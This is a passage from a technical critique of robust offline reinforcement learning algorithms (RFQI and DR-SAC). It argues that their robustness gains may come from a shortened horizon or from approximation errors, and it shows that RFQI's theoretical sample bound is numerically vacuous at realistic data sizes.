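Suppose four similar long hops lead to states worth 10, 10, 10 and 0, and four similar short hops lead to states worth 8, 8, 8 and 6. Both groups have a mean of 7.5, so the shorter horizon alone would give both a worst-case value of 3.75. If the dual network can learn only one cap for each group, it learns 10 for the long hops and 8 for the short ones. The mean results are then 2.5 for the long hops and 3.5 for the short ones, so RFQI ranks the short hops higher.

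In this case the network treats differences between neighbouring records as if they were randomness in a single hop. The resulting policy avoids places where small deviations are dangerous, much like a policy for a Wasserstein ball, and this could well help with a stiff knee. But the size of the effect depends on how poorly the network fits, which $\rho$ does not control. For Hopper, the dual network has about 5,200 weights and trains on 1,000 transitions at a time, so it may fit them closely enough that the effect is small.

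One could separate these explanations by training FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 on the same logs and running the policy in the same altered simulators. Panaganti and colleagues used 0.99 for both algorithms. If the new FQI policy did as well as RFQI, the robust update would have contributed only a shorter horizon. If RFQI still did better, the errors of the dual network would be a likely reason. The comparison would be quick, because FQI took 7 minutes to train on Cui and colleagues' Cartpole task.

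### What could make DR-SAC robust

A KL ball around a deterministic kernel contains only that kernel, so DR-SAC's robust update with exact expectations is the same as the ordinary SAC update at every radius. DR-SAC still kept more of its return than SAC in altered simulators, so the difference must come from DR-SAC's approximations.

The most likely source is the autoencoder that generates next states. If its samples for a state-action pair vary, the KL ball around them contains more than one distribution. When the values of the samples are roughly normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the dual expression is $m-\tau^2/(2\lambda)-\lambda\rho$. The best choice is $\lambda=\tau/\sqrt{2\rho}$, which gives a worst case of

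$$m-\tau\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

At the radius of 0.5 that Cui and colleagues used for Pendulum, DR-SAC therefore subtracts about one standard deviation of the generated values. At 0.2, the radius for Reacher and Half-Cheetah, it subtracts 0.63 standard deviations. The policy learns to avoid actions whose value would change a lot if the next state were slightly different. This again resembles the protection from a Wasserstein ball, with the autoencoder's errors acting as its radius.

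For the cart, these errors would have to give the generated velocities a standard deviation of at least 0.027 m/s for the ball to include a copy of the generated distribution shifted by 0.033 m/s. This calculation uses the radius of 0.75 from the Cartpole experiments. Even then, the ball would not contain the heavier cart's actual kernel, which still has a single outcome.

In a deterministic simulator, a perfectly trained autoencoder would produce no spread in its sampled next states. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstructed next state plus a penalty for storing information in the latent numbers. The next state depends only on the state and action, so the decoder can reconstruct it without the latent numbers, and both terms can fall to zero. All samples for a given state and action would then be identical, so better training of the autoencoder would turn DR-SAC back into SAC.

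The network that supplies $\lambda$ could also affect the results. If all samples are equal, the best $\lambda$ is zero, but the network takes only five gradient steps per update, so its output may stay above zero. The update then subtracts $\gamma\rho\lambda$ even though the samples have no spread. This changes the policy if $\lambda$ differs between actions, but the formula doesn't guarantee that $\lambda$ is larger for the risky ones.

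Cui and colleagues' ablations do not settle the question. DR-SAC kept its lead over SAC in Pendulum with several autoencoder sizes and with a diffusion model, which counts against the lead depending on one generator's particular errors. But they do not report how much the generated next states varied, so both kinds of generator may have produced enough variation to affect the results. Measuring that variation would take a few minutes with the published code. One could also replace the generator with an accurate prediction plus noise of a known size and check whether robustness grows with the noise.

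The bound in their appendix does not cover this mechanism. It requires the estimated dynamics to have the same possible next states as the true dynamics. In a deterministic simulator, each state and action has only one possible next state, so the estimate must be perfect, and DR-SAC is then the same as SAC.

### RFQI's bound at a million transitions

RFQI's theorem contains numbers, so we can compare its bound with the size of the experiments. Take a log of a million transitions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, and set both the coverage constant and the logarithm of the class sizes to 1. The sampling term is then

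$$\frac{16}{0.5\times0.01^3}\sqrt{\frac{18}{10^6}}\approx1.4\times10^5.$$

The theorem scales rewards to at most 1 per step, so no discounted return can exceed 100. Its bound on the policy's loss is more than a thousand times that maximum. Reducing the bound to 100 would take $1.8\times10^{12}$ transitions, and it would still be uninformative because it would equal the largest possible return.

Setting the logarithm and the coverage constant to 1 understates the bound. With 32-bit weights, the logarithm for one Q-network and the dual network in Hopper is about 3 million, which multiplies the bound by 1,700. With continuous actions, the coverage constant is infinite.

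Comparing the bound with 100 also understates how loose it is. In a ball of radius 0.5, the adversary can send the robot to the fail state with probability one half at every step, so all robust values lie between 0 and 1.98. In CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, a policy that balances the pole forever has a robust value of 1.980, and one that drops it after ten steps has 1.978. The bound becomes tight enough to distinguish these two policies only at about $6\times10^{21}$ transitions, whereas the CartPole log had $10^5$.

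This also limits the theorem's guarantee for the random-action tests, the only kind of test inside RFQI's ball. Even a perfect robust policy would have a guaranteed discounted return of only 1.98, equivalent to keeping the cart's pole up for two steps.

Theorists would reply that such a bound is meant to show how the error changes with the amount of data, the coverage, the horizon and the radius, not to forecast the error itself. The bound has to hold for the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, and its proof adds up many generous estimates. On this view, what matters is that a hundred times as much data reduces the sampling error by a factor of ten, even if the starting value is absurd.

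The reply is reasonable, but parts of the scaling are also doubtful. At $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factors for horizon and radius in RFQI's data requirement come to $4\times10^{12}$. For finite problems with a simulator and the same kind of ambiguity set, Shi and colleagues proved that the corresponding factors come to $2\times10^4$ and that no algorithm can improve on this scaling in general. RFQI's problem may be harder because the settings differ, but a gap of eight orders of magnitude suggests that much of the dependence on horizon and radius comes from the proof. The derivation for deterministic simulators also suggests this, since raising $\rho$ shortens the true horizon while RFQI's bound still uses 100 steps.

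Lu and colleagues' comparison of sample complexities understates RFQI's dependence on the horizon. For a gap of $\varepsilon$, they list the fourth power of the effective horizon, but the theorem gives the sixth. At $\gamma=0.99$, the sixth power means 10,000 times as much data as the fourth.

### Whether any test examined the scaling

The tests of RFQI and DR-SAC in altered simulators did not vary the amount of data, and the offline algorithms compared on each task all learned from a log of the same size. Both groups tried several radii but published results only for the best one. RFQI's results for Hopper's motor range differed between two logs, which shows that the data matter, but this difference doesn't test the predicted effect of coverage because Panaganti and colleagues did not measure either log's coverage.

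Shi and Chi's betting game comes closest to such a test, because they varied the number of samples and, separately, the coin's probability of heads. The results support their theory for small finite problems but provide little evidence about neural networks.

The theorem and the tests also use different measures of success.

| | RFQI's theorem | RFQI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dynamics | Any kernel in the ball, chosen separately for every state-action pair | One altered setting, the same in every state |
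| Measure | Lowest expected discounted return | Average total reward at each setting |
| Comparison | Best robust policy | Ordinary policy trained on the same log |
| Data | Independent records that cover every policy | Logged runs of one controller, with or without added random actions |

The theorem bounds how far RFQI can fall short of the best robust policy. The tests examine whether RFQI beats FQI, which the theorem does not predict. If the ball describes the wrong changes, a method could come close to the best robust policy and still perform worse than an ordinary one under every physical change tested.

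Averages and worst cases can also rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns 3,000, 3,000, 2,900 and 1,400 points as damping rises from its standard value in steps of 10%, and another earns 2,400 at every setting. The first has the higher average, 2,575, but the second has the better worst case. Readers can find the lowest score in the published curves, which show each setting separately, but the worst of a few settings of one parameter is still far milder than the worst kernel in a ball.

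In a deterministic simulator with a fail state, a policy's robust value, the quantity in the theorem, is its ordinary return with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$, so researchers could measure it directly in a few runs with the standard physics. The proofs thus concern performance over about two steps in the unaltered Hopper, while the tests measure performance over up to 1,000 steps in an altered one.

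Varying the size of the log would also help show what RFQI's radius does in practice. Hu and colleagues found that the best discount factor rose, meaning a longer horizon, as they added more runs from a partly trained controller to the log. If the radius works mainly by shortening the horizon, the best radius in the unaltered simulator should therefore fall as the log grows. If it protects against changed dynamics, the best radius for a given change in damping should level off above zero.
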